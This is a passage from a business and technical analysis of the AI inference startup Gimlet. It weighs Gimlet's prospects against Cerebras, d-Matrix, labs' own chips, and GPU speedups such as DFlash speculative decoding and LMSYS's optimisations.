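Nvidia and AMD have no such reason to work together, because each would be helping the other sell GPUs. An operator would still need Gimlet, or its own engineers, to manage GPUs from both companies as one system, or to add Intel's chips or d-Matrix's cards. Gimlet's independence is therefore most valuable when the chips could replace each other. Combining such chips helps a buyer bargain and keep older machines in use, but the largest speed gains come from chips that do different jobs, and the makers of those chips are now willing to cooperate.

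#### Who gets the wafers?

Cerebras plans to have 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity, seven times what it has agreed to supply to Gimlet. It will decide how many wafers to sell and how many to keep for its own cloud, so if wafers are scarce, Gimlet will be competing with that cloud for them.

Cerebras may also have lower costs. SemiAnalysis estimated that a CS-3 with its memory server costs Cerebras about $450,000 to make. If a CS-4 costs the same and Gimlet pays $1 million for each wafer, Gimlet has to earn back $200,000 a year over five years, while Cerebras would have to earn back only $90,000 a year on an identical machine in its own cloud. If Gimlet paid $500,000 instead, it would have to earn back $100,000 a year, only slightly more than Cerebras.

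Cerebras does have reasons to treat Gimlet well. A shortage of data-centre space has already hurt its profits, and Gimlet will find the space and operate the machines. Selling to Gimlet also makes Cerebras a little less dependent on OpenAI.

d-Matrix is in a similar position, as a partner that also sells directly to operators. It offers Corsair in ready-made racks, which spare a buyer the work of choosing servers and connecting them. The buyer still needs GPUs, along with software to divide each job between the two kinds of chip. d-Matrix took its best-known speed figures from Gimlet's test, which suggests that it still relies on a partner for that software. If it found another source, Gimlet would keep the business of customers who don't want to run the equipment themselves, but it would lose its special place in d-Matrix's sales.

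### AI labs with their own hardware

The largest AI labs can deal with chip makers directly. OpenAI's 750-megawatt agreement with Cerebras is more than seven times the size of Gimlet's. Anthropic signed $517 billion of computing deals in 11 months, according to a headline in The Information. If Gimlet's contracted revenue is $2 billion, it equals about 0.4% of that.

A lab that buys from Cerebras also gets help running large models. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) explains how the company spreads Kimi K3, a model with about three trillion parameters, over many wafers. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes and need at least 35 wafers, not counting the memory for users' caches. Cerebras says such models run at 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second. Labs can therefore get fast answers from frontier models without Gimlet,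 though not yet at the 3,000 tokens per second that Gimlet has promised to aim for.

OpenAI has also designed its own chip, Jalapeño, for both high throughput and low delay. If it achieved both, OpenAI would have less reason to split a model between different chips. But a chip has little room for fast memory, so a single design will probably be somewhat slower or have somewhat lower throughput than a good pair of specialised chips.

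If OpenAI's Jalapeño chip succeeds, it would hurt Gimlet mainly by removing OpenAI as a possible customer. Other companies won't be able to use the chip unless OpenAI decides to sell it. The chip could even make scheduling harder for OpenAI, which would then have to keep Nvidia's GPUs, Cerebras's wafers and its own chips busy. Gimlet's software is meant for this problem, but OpenAI has the engineers to write its own.

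OpenAI reportedly hired Gimlet to tune models for Cerebras chips, so even a lab with plenty of hardware may want outside help. This work could last, but it is a smaller business than the one Gimlet's investors paid for, because a lab that owns its machines will pay Gimlet for software and engineering but won't need to rent capacity in Gimlet's cloud.

### Faster software on ordinary GPUs

An operator can also speed up the GPUs it already has. In June 2026 Nvidia advertised a gain of up to 15 times from DFlash, a form of speculative decoding that researchers at the University of California, San Diego had published in February.

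DFlash uses a small diffusion model that fills in a whole block of missing tokens in one pass instead of predicting them one at a time. The small model draws on the large model's internal calculations, which help it predict the tokens accurately. The large model then checks the block in the usual way.

NVIDIA tested DFlash with gpt-oss-120b, the same model that Gimlet used in its Corsair test, on a server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The gain depends heavily on what one measures:

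| What the test measured | Compared with | Gain from DFlash |
|---|---|---|
| Total throughput on coding tasks, at 500–600 tokens per second for each user | GPUs without speculation | More than 15 times |
| The same | GPUs with EAGLE-3, an earlier drafting method | 1.5 times |
| Speed per user with the same number of users, average of six kinds of task | GPUs without speculation | 2.3 times |
| The same, for EAGLE-3 instead of DFlash | GPUs without speculation | 1.7 times |

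The 15-fold gain is in the number of users the server can handle at a given speed, not in the speed each one gets. Without speculation, the server can give each user 500 to 600 tokens per second only when it has very few users. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gives a single user 550. DFlash might raise that user's speed to 1,200, a little more than double. The operator could then add users until each one's speed fell back to 550. If that happened at 15 users, total throughput would be 8,250 tokens per second, 15 times the original 550.

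An operator that already uses EAGLE-3 should expect a gain of about 1.5 times at these speeds. The gain also depends on the task, since DFlash made coding 2.6 times faster than ordinary decoding but writing only 1.8 times faster.

DFlash especially weakens the case for combining GPUs with Corsair. In the earlier example, a draft model with 1.6 billion parameters needed 0.67 milliseconds to make eight guesses on a Rubin GPU and 0.085 milliseconds on Corsair. A block drafter of the same size would make all eight in one pass, which takes about 0.083 milliseconds on the GPU. If its guesses were as good, the GPU alone would match the mixed system. Moving the block drafter to Corsair would shorten a round of about 3.2 milliseconds by only another 0.07, and the large model's internal results would then have to be sent over the network every round.

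So Gimlet's only detailed speed test is of the setup that better drafting is most likely to replace. DFlash is a much weaker substitute for Cerebras's wafers, because the GPUs still have to read the large model's weights from slower memory in every round. Gimlet can also use DFlash, since it is open source.

#### What LMSYS achieved on four GPUs

More careful engineering can help as much as a new drafting method. LMSYS is a research organisation that works on open-source software for running AI models. Its *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor* describes how engineers sped up Ling-3.0-flash on four Blackwell GPUs. They tested it with one user at a time, using about 8,200 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens.

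With speculative decoding, the system initially produced 288 tokens per second. The GPUs were busy for only about two-thirds of each round, partly because the program controlling them waited for one round to finish before preparing the next. Removing such delays and rewriting some kernels raised the speed to 606 tokens per second. A new drafting method, DSpark, then raised it to 1,120 by producing almost ten tokens per round instead of just over three.

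The comparison for the second step is more reliable because LMSYS tested both versions with the same 1,000 requests on the same machine. But the requests were synthetic, and LMSYS warns that the number of accepted guesses depends on the text, so real users might see a smaller gain from DSpark.

The test is still a useful check on Gimlet's figures. At 1,120 tokens per second, a request takes about 0.9 seconds, including the time to process the prompt. In Gimlet's best-known example, requests of nearly the same length took just under two seconds with Corsair. Judging by the memory its weights take up, Ling-3.0-flash has about as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b.

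The comparison isn't quite fair to Gimlet. LMSYS devoted four GPUs to a single user, which is expensive, whereas Gimlet compared systems that used the same energy. Ling-3.0-flash also has an unusual design that reduces the computing needed to process long texts. But a customer who uses a model of this size and cares only about speed can get very fast service from GPUs alone. Gimlet's advantage would have to come from serving more such customers with the same power, or from larger models.

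### How Gimlet answers

Asgar and colleagues are developing new ways to divide a model, but Gimlet's main reply is that its software can move work to whatever hardware is available.

Suppose a site has enough GPUs to process prompts, and enough wafers to write answers, for 100 requests per second. If answers became longer and the wafers could handle only 60 requests per second, two-fifths of the GPUs would be idle. Gimlet's software could use them to write the remaining answers, but those answers would arrive more slowly, which might not satisfy customers who had paid extra for speed. The design from Nvidia and Cerebras also lets an operator move GPUs to other work, so the idea isn't unique to Gimlet.

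Raghuram and colleagues add that Gimlet handles the whole job, from compiling a model to designing the pipes. This is an advantage over a chip maker's reference design, which an operator still has to build and run. It matters less to someone who buys tokens from a cloud such as AWS or Cerebras, which will have done that work already.

Asgar told Cherney that very fast inference is useful in cybersecurity, voice applications and financial analysis. Many companies in these fields don't want to run a data centre, so they are natural customers for Gimlet's cloud. But they can also change suppliers easily. A company that reaches a model through a standard interface may need to change only a few lines of code to try Cerebras or Nebius instead, unless it has signed a long contract or uses a model that only one of them offers.
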